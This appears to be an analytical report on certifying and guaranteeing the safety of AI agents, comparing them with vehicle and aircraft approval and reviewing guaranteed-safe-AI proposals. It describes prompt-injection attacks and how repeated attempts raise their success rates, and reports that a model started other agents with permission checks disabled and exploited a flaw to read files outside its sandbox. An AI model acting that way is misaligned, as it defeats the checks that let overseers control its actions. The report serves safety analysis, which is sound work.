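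They also find a gap in some of these cases. One published example offers evidence for the claim that a model poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, but no argument connecting the two. If a model failed 50 hacking exercises, for example, the argument would have to explain why it would also fail against real networks, where an attacker may have better tools and more time.

Feakins and colleagues do credit the evaluations themselves with "significant rigour", and developers' recent practice answers part of the criticism. OpenAI has allowed outside tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4, and its new assessments concentrate on training and internal use. Apollo will examine four claims there:

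- training did not reward models for subverting human control;
- strong tests do not provoke subversion;
- models have not attempted it during internal use;
- the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

The first claim concerns how OpenAI made the model, which is the kind of evidence Feakins and colleagues find missing. The last claim matters for the two before it, because finding no attempts at subversion would prove little if a model could plan it without leaving a trace. Evaluation awareness weakens the second claim in particular.

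The comparison with engines is also limited, because no developer can yet derive a language model's behaviour from its training data in the way an engineer can calculate why a fan blade should survive a bird of a given weight. The case for approving a model therefore has to rely more on tests than the case for approving an engine, however carefully the developer made the earlier decisions.

### One model in thousands of products

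Type approval applies to one design in one domain, which remains a problem even if a model has a good safety case. Suppose 2,000 products use the same model and its developer updates it eight times a year. Reassessing every product after every update would take 16,000 assessments a year. If each took one person two weeks, a single model would occupy about 700 assessors. If only the one product in ten with a high-risk purpose needed reassessment, about 70 would be enough. This is a practical reason to sort products by purpose, as the AI Act does.

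ISO 26262, a standard on failures in vehicle electronics, lets car manufacturers reuse a supplier's assessment of a part. The supplier analyses the part as a "safety element out of context" and states how it assumes customers will use it, and each manufacturer checks that its own car fits those assumptions. McDermid and colleagues have found this difficult even for an electric motor, because covering every arrangement of motors is more complicated than analysing one actual car. One car might have a motor for each front wheel and another on the rear axle, while a different car has motors only at the back. A sudden surge from a motor that drives one wheel can pull the car sideways, whereas a surge on the axle mainly speeds it up.

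A language model can be set up in far more ways. Its developer could state assumptions such as "a person approves every payment", and the maker of each product could check that they hold. But the developer still could not judge how much harm a mistake would do, because, as Khlaaf argued, that depends on how the model is used.

Assessing companies at regular intervals avoids the need to count updates. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over one month, without tying the assessment to a particular release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives another reason for this approach: many risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model. A periodic review can examine those procedures, but it provides very little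 information about a hotel-booking agent that another company builds with the model.

For such products, an assessor could approve the permissions and the guard instead of the model. As with run-time assurance, a travel company could get approval for a €1,500 payment limit enforced by its bank, then change models freely. The approval would cover overspending but not booking a dishonest hotel. The assessor would, however, need to review the guard when models become much more capable, because AISI's July tests showed that a safe assumption about internet access can become outdated.

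### Autonomy certificates

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, proposes a form of approval designed for agents. It defines five levels by the user's role. For an agent that books hotels, they might look like this:

1. **Operator**: the user plans and books, and the agent helps when asked.
2. **Collaborator**: they share the work, and the user can take over at any time.
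3. **Consultant**: the agent plans and does the work but asks about the user's preferences.
4. **Approver**: the agent asks only when it is stuck or before an important step, such as paying.
5. **Observer**: the user can read the logs and switch the agent off, but not otherwise intervene.

A certificate would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, given its model, instructions, tools and environment. The developer would submit the agent with an "autonomy case", an argument that it never exceeds that level. An outside body, such as a government institute, a nonprofit or a company, would run private tests before issuing the certificate. Other agents could read the certificate before working with the certified agent.

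Like type approval, the certificate covers a particular design in a stated environment, so it is more specific than an assessment of the underlying model. It also has the same problem with updates, since a new tool, environment or model can invalidate it. The essay allows a faster review for minor changes, but somebody has to decide which changes are minor. Waymo's school-bus fault came from an improvement in prediction that probably looked harmless on its own.

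The proposed test has a different weakness, which is that it measures how much help an agent needs rather than how independently it acts. An agent first attempts tasks alone and is rated level 5 if it succeeds often enough. Otherwise, the tester gradually increases human involvement until the agent succeeds often enough. An agent that never consults its user and usually books the wrong hotel could fail every round and receive no level, even though it acts with complete autonomy.

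A low autonomy level does not guarantee safety either. According to the essay, the risks are similar if a level 4 agent needs only a simple approval to do what a level 5 agent does alone. Users may also approve requests without reading them. The certificate would be most dependable where ordinary software enforces the level, such as a payment tool that cannot run until the user confirms the amount and recipient. That restriction would still hold if the model changed, provided the agent had no other way to pay.

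## How the internet differs from roads and airspace

Several of the limits that physics, law and operators set for cars and aircraft are weaker or missing on the internet, though it still has some, such as what a server will accept.

### People who choose what the agent reads

An attacker on the internet can learn from a failed attempt and choose different words, whereas ice doesn't become more slippery because the last car crossed it safely. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) lists documents, tool results, support tickets and web pages among the places where an agent may come across planted instructions.

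Hostile people also interfere with cars and aircraft. In 2023, protesters in San Francisco disabled robotaxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets, and false satellite-navigation signals have misled airliners about their position. The protesters had to walk up to each car. False signals can affect many aircraft at once, but only within the transmitter's range. By contrast, someone can send an email from any country for almost nothing.

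Agents are also vulnerable because text can be both data and a command. A language model receives its user's request and a stranger's web page in the same form, and it can mistake one for the other. A stop sign is also both information and a command, and pilots follow radio instructions without proof of who is speaking, but the range of possible commands on roads and in airspace is much smaller. A fake stop sign can make a car stop, whereas text planted in a web page can contain instructions for anything the agent's tools can do.

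### How often prompt injection succeeds

Developers' own tests suggest that agents became much harder to hijack between late 2025 and late 2026. The table shows results from Anthropic and OpenAI. "Safeguards" are protections added around the model. Anthropic published the first result itself, and the others come from accounts by Superalign, VentureBeat, Digital Applied (2026), The Decoder (*Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection, the biggest security flaw*) and Cross (2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*).

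| Model | Setting | Successful attacks | Account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Browser | 8.0%; 1.4% with improved safeguards | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Desktop | About 18% on one attempt; nearly 80% within 200, or over 50% with safeguards | Superalign |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding | 7.03% on one attempt; 2.09% with safeguards | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser | 31% before safeguards | VentureBeat |
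| Claude Fable 5 | Coding | 0.41% | Digital Applied |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser | 0% across 129 scenarios | The Decoder |
| GPT-6 Sol | Untrusted content | 2.87% | Cross |

The rows are not directly comparable because the attackers and the number of attempts differed. Results also depend heavily on the setting. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in one coding test but did badly as a desktop agent.

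Opus 5's result is impressive, but by the 3/p rule, 129 independent scenarios without a successful attack rule out only attack success rates above about 2.3%. The scenarios also cover only the attacks the testers tried. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

Independent tests have found higher rates, partly because they used older models. Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total* lists May 2026 results on the LivePI benchmark ranging from 10.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 29.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a November 2026 benchmark of long office tasks, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor is a security company with a commercial reason to emphasise successful attacks, while model developers have a reason to emphasise failed ones.

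Testing against many attacks can also give false confidence. In *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands*, Zorz (2026) reports that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection may contain the same attack many times. An agent that resists 10,000 versions of one attack may still fail against a different one.

### Why a low rate is not enough

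The security company Gray Swan tested Claude Opus 4.5 against repeated strong attacks. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals but still falls*, a single attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time. The success rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100.

If every attempt had the same chance p of success, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be:

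1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

For p = 4.7%, the formula gives 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100. The measured rates are lower, probably because some targets were easy to attack and others resisted almost every attempt. Retrying still made success 13 times as likely. An attacker who doesn't care which agent to hijack can also look for the easy targets.

Newer models do better here too. On a Gray Swan test that allowed 15 attempts, the attack success rate fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. But an attacker can make far more than 15 attempts. By the 3/p rule, if one independent attempt in 1,000 succeeds, about 3,000 attempts give an attacker a 95% chance of at least one success, and sending 3,000 emails costs little. An attacker might also be able to practise on a private copy of the agent, in which case the victim would see only the attempt that worked.

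Attacks on agents are also likely to become more common once criminals find one that makes money, whereas heavy rain does not become more frequent because a car handles it badly. A failure rate measured before that increase would be too low afterwards, even if the agent stayed the same.

Developers do not always publish what outsiders need to judge this. A VentureBeat comparison found that Anthropic had published success rates for 1 to 200 attempts, while OpenAI and Google had not. An independent test of GPT-5.2 found a similar effect for jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get a model to break its rules. The success rate rose from 4.3% to 78.5% when the attack continued over several turns.

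McDermid and colleagues contrast attack success rates in the tens of percent with traditional safety targets, which might allow one unsafe failure in a million operations. A higher rate is more tolerable if the agent can search for hotels but not pay for them.

### Speed, reach and shared faults

In four minutes, a car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 3.3 km. In the same time, an agent can act on computers in several countries, and its developer can start many more copies of it. Copies that use the same model are likely to make the same mistake when given the same input.

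Suppose a service runs 10,000 agents, and each has a one in 10,000 chance of causing harm on a given day. If they fail independently, about one agent causes harm each day, and more than six almost never do. If they always fail together, nothing happens for 27 years on average, and then all 10,000 cause harm at once. The average is one harmful failure a day in both cases. But in the second case, the service has about a 70% chance of causing no harm in its first ten years, so experience would give little warning.

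Vehicles can share faults too, as the Waymo recalls and the 737 MAX showed. But those faults took time to cause harm, because each vehicle had to encounter the conditions that triggered the fault. The two 737 MAX crashes, for example, were more than four months apart.

Using a second model as a guard may not solve the problem because, as McDermid and colleagues warn, two models trained on the same data will probably have similar limitations. A single software fault can also affect devices whose owners have no connection to one another. OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Review Fails to Detect Vulnerability, Enabling $100 Million Bitcoin Theft* (2026) describes a flaw in the software of Coldcard, a device that stores bitcoin. The manufacturer's AI review missed the flaw, and attackers used it to steal more than $100 million.

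### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, which North Korea denies. This timeline combines details of Binance's own investigation from AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026) and Muncaster (2026), in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*:

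| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June | An engineer who works on Binance's wallets clicks a malicious advertisement and downloads a tampered tool. Binance replaces the computer, but the hackers have learned who works on the wallets |
| September | A second engineer attends a fake job interview and downloads an "assignment" that contains malware |
| 20 October | From that engineer's computer, the hackers use an internal Binance AI tool to gain control of two wallet engineers' computers |
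| 29 October, before 20:00 UTC | They use stolen credentials to run a malicious program |
| 20:05–20:09 | Five wallets send 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP to the hackers |
| 23:56 | The last unauthorised transfer takes place |

Commentators disagree about how much the AI tool mattered. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, writes that the hackers used it "to take control of the exchange's wallets". Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were*, blames "vibe coding", or letting AI write software. The engineer who downloaded the tampered tool in June was trying to install an AI coding assistant.

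By contrast, the security executive Ori Segal says in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that only the use of the victim's own AI was new. The fake recruiter, malware and stolen credentials were familiar methods, and none of them needed a model. Tyler Reguly of the security company Fortra, whom Muncaster quotes, emphasises controls on what employees can download and run on company laptops.

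The timeline supports Segal's narrower claim. The AI tool helped the hackers get from one engineer's computer to two others, but they needed stolen credentials to move the money. Muncaster doesn't explain what the tool did, so it is unclear whether an ordinary administration program would have worked as well. He doesn't mention prompt injection either. Binance later rebuilt the tool and its access controls, which suggests the tool's permissions were part of the problem.

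The theft is clearer evidence about speed, because it shows that a fallback for such a fast system has to be ready before an attack. Suspending withdrawals did not stop every transfer, and Binance had to work out new procedures for revoking the hackers' authorisations while the theft continued. It reported about $2.85 billion in frozen assets, roughly 45% of the amount stolen.

### Changes without notice

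Aviation authorities publish planned changes to routes and procedures on a fixed 28-day cycle and issue notices about temporary hazards. Roads change less predictably, although road crews normally put up signs. A website's owner can redesign a payment page overnight or show different prices to different visitors, usually without telling anyone. A tool's provider can change what the tool does without changing its name, and another agent may behave differently after its developer updates the model.

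Many programming interfaces for online services have version numbers, and their providers often announce in advance when they will withdraw an old version. An agent that uses only such interfaces has a more stable environment than one that reads ordinary web pages.

Changes online can also alter the agent itself. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety*, note that tools, memory and the environment can all contaminate an agent. Someone who edits a public page such as a Wikipedia article might affect models that developers later train on it. The survey cites research in which harmful material had lasting effects even at only 0.1% of the training data. Developers also train cars on recorded traffic, but contaminating those recordings would usually require staging events on real streets.

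### New tasks and new tools

A car has much the same task on every trip: reach the destination, obey the law and avoid crashes. A passenger might ask a taxi to stop somewhere unusual, but that doesn't change what counts as a crash, so engineers can write most of the safety property φ once. For an agent, part of φ changes with each request. For example, deleting 500 emails might be what one user wants and a disaster for another.

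Some agents can also write programs, which lets them give themselves new abilities during a task. Suppose a developer gives an agent no email tool but lets it run code. The agent could write a program that sends email, unless the computer or network blocks it. A list of approved tools therefore doesn't limit what this agent can do.

Agents occasionally get around their restrictions. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, which reports the model's safety tests, describes cases in which the model started other agents with permission checks disabled in order to complete the user's task. This happened in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, but that could still mean up to 100 cases a day for a service that produces a million outputs daily. The nearest equivalent for a car is a software update, but the manufacturer writes the update and can test it before any car uses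 it.

### No agreed measure of harm

Waymo can compare its crashes per million miles with those of human drivers. Agents have no equivalent of a mile, since one task may be a quick search and another may take days. The harms they cause are also difficult to add together, because someone would have to decide how many wrong hotel bookings are as bad as one leaked medical record.

Existing records of AI incidents do not solve this. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that lists individual events. One entry is the $100 million Coldcard theft. Another, *Binance Launches Agent OS Allowing AI Agents to Trade Without Built-In Loss* (2026), concerns a product that could expose its users to losses. A count of events would give the theft and the possible future loss equal weight. Neither entry gives the number of tasks that went well, which is needed to calculate a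 failure rate.

Choosing a human benchmark is difficult for cars too. For a specific office job, a company could set one by measuring how often its employees pay false invoices or open malicious files. The benchmark would allow some errors, since people make mistakes too, as the Binance engineers did. But an agent with the same average error rate as employees would be less safe, because copies of an agent are more likely than employees to make the same mistake at the same time.

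### What is easier online

Digital environments are also easier to record than roads and airspace. An agent's input is computer data, so its developer can store an exact copy. A car's log is less complete, because it contains only what the sensors detected and may leave out an object they missed. Anthropic could count cases as rare as those above because it was monitoring the model's outputs.

Exact logs make replay possible. A developer can give a model the same input 1,000 times and count its mistakes, then change one detail and repeat the test, as AISI did after its July incident. Nobody can do this with a real crash. As with recorded traffic, replay becomes less reliable once the agent departs from the log, because someone then has to simulate the replies to its new actions.

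Snapshots can save the complete state of a virtual machine before a risky step and restore it afterward. They work well for files and programs inside the machine, but they can't undo emails or payments already sent.

**Typed interfaces** accept only specified kinds of values. For example, a payment interface might require a positive amount, a currency and an account number. A guard can check exactly whether the amount is below €1,500, whereas a car has to infer from camera images whether a lane is closed.

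Permissions are the closest digital equivalent of physical limits. If a database gives an agent read-only access, the agent can't use that access to delete records, even if a planted instruction persuades it to try. Developers can choose these limits, unlike the laws of motion. But the software that enforces a permission may have flaws. During outside testing, Mythos 5.1 exploited such a flaw to read files outside its sandbox, an incident Anthropic rated low in severity. Someone also has to set the limits, and Binance's trading product leaves loss limits to its users.

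### A company's internal systems

These advantages are greatest where one organisation controls the environment. An agent that processes invoices inside a company has much more predictable surroundings than one that shops on the open internet:

| | Open internet | Company's internal systems |
|---|---|---|
| Who can write what the agent reads | Almost anyone | Mostly employees, but also outsiders who send emails, invoices or job applications |
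| Notice of changes | Often none | The company can require it |
| Other parties | Often unidentified | Mostly known accounts |
| Logs | Usually only the agent's side | The company can record both sides |
| Undoing a mistake | May depend on a stranger | Often possible from a backup |

A company can therefore describe the databases, forms and permissions its agent will encounter in enough detail to build a useful environment model. It can also block certain outcomes even if the agent is hijacked. In *Prompt Injection Evals*, the infrastructure engineer Mikhalev (2026) tested six models behind the same boundary and reports that nothing left the company. This is only one engineer's test, but the approach is promising because it doesn't require the model to recognise every attack.

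A model of internal systems still has to include attackers. The hackers who attacked Binance got in through employees' computers and then used the company's own AI tool. A safer model would include an attacker who may control any one employee's account. The AI tool should then not let one engineer take control of another's computer, even if the request comes from a genuine account.

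## Whether guarantees for AI agents need a verified environment model

Suppose a company promises that its AI agent will never send a payment above £100. The company can block any larger payment with a guard placed between the agent and the bank. The guard needs no information about who receives the money or what they do with it, so the promise holds whatever happens in the outside world.

A guarantee that the agent will never fund a fraud is much harder to keep. Suppose two plumbers each ask for an £80 deposit, and one of them is a thief with a copied website. Nothing in the payments shows which one is the thief, so a guard that checks only the payments would have to block both to stop every fraud.

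The £100 limit is an output property, because it concerns only what the agent sends. "Never funds a fraud" is a consequence property, because it concerns what happens afterwards. Here are some promises the company might make:

| Promise | What the guard has to know | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No payment above £100 | The amount | The agent sends a thief £100 fifty times |
| At most £300 a day in total | The amounts already sent that day | The agent sends a thief £300 every day |
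| Payments only to listed accounts | The list | A listed firm turns out to be dishonest |
| No payment that funds a fraud | What each recipient will do with the money | Harms other than fraud |

An output limit can still bound some consequences. With the daily limit, fraud costs the user at most £300 a day, as long as money can leave the account only through the guard and the bank adds no charges. Those two assumptions are a very small environment model, and the company can check both with the bank.

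The bound covers only the user's money, though, not the harm a criminal might do to somebody else with £80. The limit can also cause harm. If the user's home insurance costs £120 to renew, the guard blocks the payment, which may leave the house uninsured if it burns down.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want guarantees about consequences. They point out that without a model of the world, one can verify only how a system's outputs relate to its inputs. Their framework has three parts, which closely match the E, φ and checking procedure of ordinary formal verification:

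- **World model**: a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect the world.
- **Safety specification**: a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable.
- **Verifier**: a procedure that checks the AI against the specification in the world model and produces evidence that others can audit.

The guarantee can be a proof, an upper limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate of that limit that improves with more computation. The verifier can check each output before it takes effect, so nobody has to understand the neural network that produced it.

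The framework's most demanding requirement is that the world model should include every possible future effect that matters to the specification, and over-approximate those effects "if feasible". The model can leave out everything else. For the £100 limit, almost nothing outside the payment system matters, but for fraud, the relevant effects include the actions of every stranger the agent might pay.

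Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide if they worked. The right-hand column applies their levels to the payment agent:

| Level | World model | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; the assumptions are implicit in the training data | The agent's training to avoid suspicious requests |
| 1 | A learned simulator that nobody can inspect | A neural network that predicts which payments will turn out to be frauds |
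| 2 | Learned models of cause and effect, tested against models made by people | Learned accounts of how frauds work, compared with investigators' own |
| 3 | Models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | The same accounts, after investigators have checked every step |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physical laws | Perhaps the guard's hardware, but not the thief |
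| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | The £100 limit |

The highest level therefore has no world model. This removes part of the apparent dispute, because the framework allows guarantees that don't depend on the environment. A developer can also mix levels, using a strict model of the machinery and a looser one of people. The hard cases are properties such as "never funds a fraud", which no useful agent could satisfy in every possible world.

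Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and easy to understand. They suggest that the model instead contain a set of possible behaviours for each person, and that the verifier check that the specification holds for all of them. This has the usual drawback of over-approximation. If the set allows any plumber to be a thief, the verifier rejects every deposit. Excluding dishonest plumbers from the set would avoid this, but then the proof would not cover fraud.

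### Is the world too complex to model?

Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to the objection that no world model could be accurate enough. The first is that the guarantee can allow for errors in the model. If the probability that the model is wrong at each step is at most ε, a plan proved safe in the model is safe in reality over n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.

For ε = 1 in 1,000, this gives 96% over 40 tool calls and 37% over 1,000. To reach 99% over 40 calls, the model could be wrong only about once in 4,000 steps. By the 3/p rule, showing this would take about 12,000 checked steps without an error. That is feasible, but the figure would apply only to steps like those checked, and an attacker would look for other steps where the model is wrong.

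A shorter task also makes the guarantee stronger. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system for a limited time, then shutting it down or moving it to a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again.

Their second reply is that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably would show that accurate world models are possible. This is plausible for the takeover scenarios they have in mind, but it doesn't cover harm by an agent that misunderstands its surroundings, as Claude Mythos 5 did in AISI's July tests. An AI carrying out a dangerous plan also needs to know only one way to cause harm, whereas a guarantee has to cover all of them.

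Finally, they argue that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That is a good reason to write the model down, but it doesn't show that anyone can make the model accurate enough to support a particular guarantee.

### Safeguarded AI in 2026

Dalrymple also led Safeguarded AI, a programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body. The programme has £59 million, according to ARIA's *Funded projects*, and runs from mid-2024 to the end of 2027. It originally aimed to show that AI could do useful work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies what the AI does.

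In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains why he cancelled the next phase of the programme's machine-learning work. General AI models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought they would soon acquire many of the necessary skills without ARIA's help. He would probably have selected none of the teams that applied.

In May 2026, the new programme director, Ammann, wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA moved the £18 million intended for machine learning into tools that let large numbers of AI agents write formal models and proofs. The first application is cybersecurity, though Ammann still hopes to apply the tools to energy grids, transport and medical devices. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page describes eight new projects, worth £22 million, to test whether AI can help prove that widely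 used software and hardware are secure. Their targets range from the containment of AI agents to code on millions of Android devices.

Cybersecurity suits formal proof because over-approximation of the environment does little harm there. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration in 2025 was a verified firewall, which controls what data may pass between two points on the internet. A proof about a firewall can cover every possible message, since a message is only a string of bits. An earlier American military research programme, HACMS, showed that verified components could withstand sustained attacks on real systems, including a crewed helicopter.

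ARIA changed its plan because of the speed of AI progress and the state of international politics, so the change is not evidence that world models fail. But proofs about firewalls will also provide little evidence about whether anyone can model a fraudster. An Oxford University project on the "formal certification of AI agents in the world", which ARIA lists as active, is closer to that question.

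Ammann also expects that as AI writes more of the proofs, people will have to concentrate on auditing the specifications and assumptions. As proofs take less effort, the environment model therefore becomes a larger share of the remaining work.

### Dickson's and Hatfield-Dodds's objections

Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that mathematical proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world. His example was the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to check its landing software for internal faults, but this guaranteed nothing about the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about a fifth of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

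Dickson also thinks the most serious threats from AI are too complicated to model. He argues that to prove a new virus is harmless, one would have to simulate its effects on a human body over years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and nobody can measure their starting state in enough detail. He expects AI to help with the proofs but doubts that it will help enough with the models in time.

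The strength of this objection depends on what is being guaranteed. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss two versions of a safe DNA synthesiser, a machine that makes DNA to order: one that cannot make certain known pathogens, and one that verifies that the risk of any harmful use of a sequence stays below a set limit. Dickson's objection is strong against the second version, because its guarantee concerns consequences in human bodies. The first version only has to compare each order with a list, but it may miss a dangerous sequence that nobody has listed, much as the £100 limit misses small frauds.

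Dickson also objects that even with a narrow proof, someone who uses a chatbot over the internet cannot tell whether the system at the other end is the one the proof describes. Ammann lists this among the programme's unsolved problems.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing tool, argues in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that even small language models are far too large for current verification tools. Dalrymple and colleagues can partly avoid this problem by checking outputs instead of the network. But he also objects that if they rely on a world model, someone still has to show that it matches reality. He would rather spend the time on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why.

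Moving a problem is still useful if doing so makes it easier. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays chess well. Similarly, the rules of a bank's payment system are much simpler than the language model that uses it, so checking payments against those rules is worthwhile. A model of who intends to commit fraud is probably not simpler than the agent, so Hatfield-Dodds has the better argument in that case.

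AISI's July tests showed that threat modelling can also miss things, though a formal model that left out attacks on outsiders would have missed them too. The advantage of a formal model is that a computer can check every combination of the events it includes. Proofs about ACAS X revealed unsafe advice in this way. Hatfield-Dodds wants verification to remain one of several approaches.

### "Provable safety modulo assumptions"

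Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, and David Manheim, who works on AI safety, had a similar disagreement about cars. Manheim had argued that engineers could design a car that provably does not cause accidents. Dietterich replied that safety in an open world cannot be proved, because a car has to recognise when it is seeing something new, and nobody can guarantee that its internal representation will separate the new from the familiar. The car also has to predict the movements of toddlers, kangaroos and people on vehicles invented after it was designed.

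Manheim accepted this as a general claim but said his own was much narrower. He compared it to proving that a program is free of certain security flaws, which is worth doing even though a criminal can still trick an employee into revealing a password.

Dietterich then suggested the name "provable safety modulo assumptions", where "modulo" means "apart from". Researchers would list their assumptions and measure progress by how far they reduced them. Manheim agreed and renamed his article.

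The new name makes clear what they had disagreed about. The proof behind the following-distance rule is sound if the car measures the speeds and the gap correctly. The car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe never classified her as a pedestrian, so in practice the assumption about perception can matter more than the proof. Manheim's narrow claim holds as long as that assumption is stated explicitly.

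Dietterich's measure of progress also works for agents. CaMeL replaces the assumption that no email contains planted instructions with the assumption that its own software enforces the rules correctly. This is progress because the developer can inspect that software but not every future email. Counting assumptions would miss this difference, because even a single assumption, such as that every recipient is honest, can be a very bad one.

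Joar Skalse, who co-led the guaranteed safe AI paper, has argued separately that a world model need not be entirely accurate. His examples are cryptography and aircraft controllers, which have useful guarantees despite simplified models. A cryptographer can assume a limit on an attacker's computing power without predicting what the attacker will try. Skalse also suggests watching for signs that the model is wrong and switching the AI to a safe mode when they appear.

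This works best when an error has effects the system can observe. If a bank changes its payment form, the guard can detect the missing field and stop. But a fraudulent plumber may send the same confirmation as an honest one, and then the user discovers the error when nobody comes to fix the sink.

### Two impossibility arguments

Some researchers argue on mathematical grounds that nobody can certify a general AI system. Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, considers a procedure that examines AI systems and decides whether each one is aligned, meaning that it behaves as intended. Ideally, the procedure would be:

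- *sound*, so that it never approves a misaligned system;
- *complete*, so that it never rejects an aligned one;
- *tractable*, so that its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the system's size.

Agarwal argues that no procedure can be all three if alignment means correct behaviour over an unlimited range of inputs. Part of the argument uses a known result that no procedure can correctly answer every neural network verification question in polynomial time if P ≠ NP, a standard assumption in computer science.

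The other part concerns testing. A system might receive a number between 0 and 1, answer "yes" if it exceeds a threshold, and count as aligned if that threshold is at most 0.05. Systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 give different answers only for numbers between those two, so tests on other numbers cannot distinguish them. Any n tests leave an untested gap at least 1/(n + 1) wide. If the boundary between aligned and misaligned systems lies in the middle of that gap, a sound procedure has to reject some aligned systems.

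This second part applies only to a procedure that treats the system as a black box. Anyone who can read the threshold in the program can settle the question by comparing it with 0.05. The proofs about ACAS X networks also covered infinitely many inputs without testing each one.

The first part is correct, but it concerns a procedure that must give the right answer for every possible network. A developer needs to verify only one system and can design it to be easy to verify. The developer can also accept a procedure that sometimes rejects a safe design.

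Agarwal also accepts that engineers can certify behaviour over a bounded set of inputs. In a small experiment, a fast and sound method certified a network of 32 hidden units over 49% of the intended region. When the region grew to 64%, the result was inconclusive. Agarwal notes that the calculation is easier than showing that the chosen region covers what the system will meet in use. Engineers face the same difficulty with an operational design domain.

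The argument also contains no model of the environment. It concerns a system's answers and doesn't address their effects.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, considers AI systems that can compute anything a computer can and can rewrite themselves without restriction. The paper claims that no algorithm can decide, for every such system, whether a safety property will survive the next rewrite. This follows from Rice's theorem (1953), which says that for any non-trivial question about what a program computes, no algorithm can answer it correctly for every program.

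Gumbau Mezquita accepts that exhaustive search can check one fixed, finite system, although this may take impossibly long. Rice's theorem also doesn't apply to questions about how a program is built, such as whether its only route to the bank passes through a particular guard.

Neither argument applies to the £100 limit, because the guard is a small, fixed program. This holds only if the agent cannot change or bypass the guard, which is worth checking because Claude Mythos 5.1 occasionally started other agents with their permission checks disabled.

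### Learned models that a verifier can check

If nobody can write an adequate world model by hand, an agent might learn one. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes agents that learn a model in a form a verifier can analyse. The verifier would certify whether the agent meets its specification in the model and how closely the model matches the real environment.

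Delgrange gives the example of a robot that delivers packages in a warehouse. It has learned mainly from the central corridor, and its model predicts that a rarely used shortcut is fast and safe. Forklifts use the shortcut, but the robot has never met one there. A good certificate would mark the route as uncertified because the robot has too little data about it.

A related method keeps every model that fits the data so far and accepts a change in behaviour only if it is an improvement in all of them. For example, a robot that normally takes a corridor won't switch to a shortcut if there are forklifts in the shortcut in any plausible model. Researchers have made this work mainly in small environments with data collected in advance.

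Delgrange presents a research agenda, not a finished system. Current estimates of a model's error are cautious and often assume that the agent has explored everywhere or that the data stay the same. An AI travel agent that visits new websites every day satisfies neither condition. It could treat an unfamiliar site as uncertified, like the shortcut, but a thief can copy a familiar site to deceive it. The forklift example involves no such deliberate deception.

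In the proposal, when something blocks the corridor, a language model revises the robot's specification and writes a new model for the verifier to check. If an agent could also revise its own safety rules, it might respond to a blocked payment by raising the limit that blocked it. An agent should be able to revise its route or plan, but a person should keep control of the limits on harm.

### Statistical guarantees

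A company could instead measure how often its agent's payments fund fraud. If reviewers check 300,000 payments and find no fraud, the 3/p rule supports the claim that the rate is below 1 in 100,000. This requires no theory of how fraud works, but it assumes that future payments will resemble past ones. Skalse suggests that even this assumption is a very simple kind of world model.

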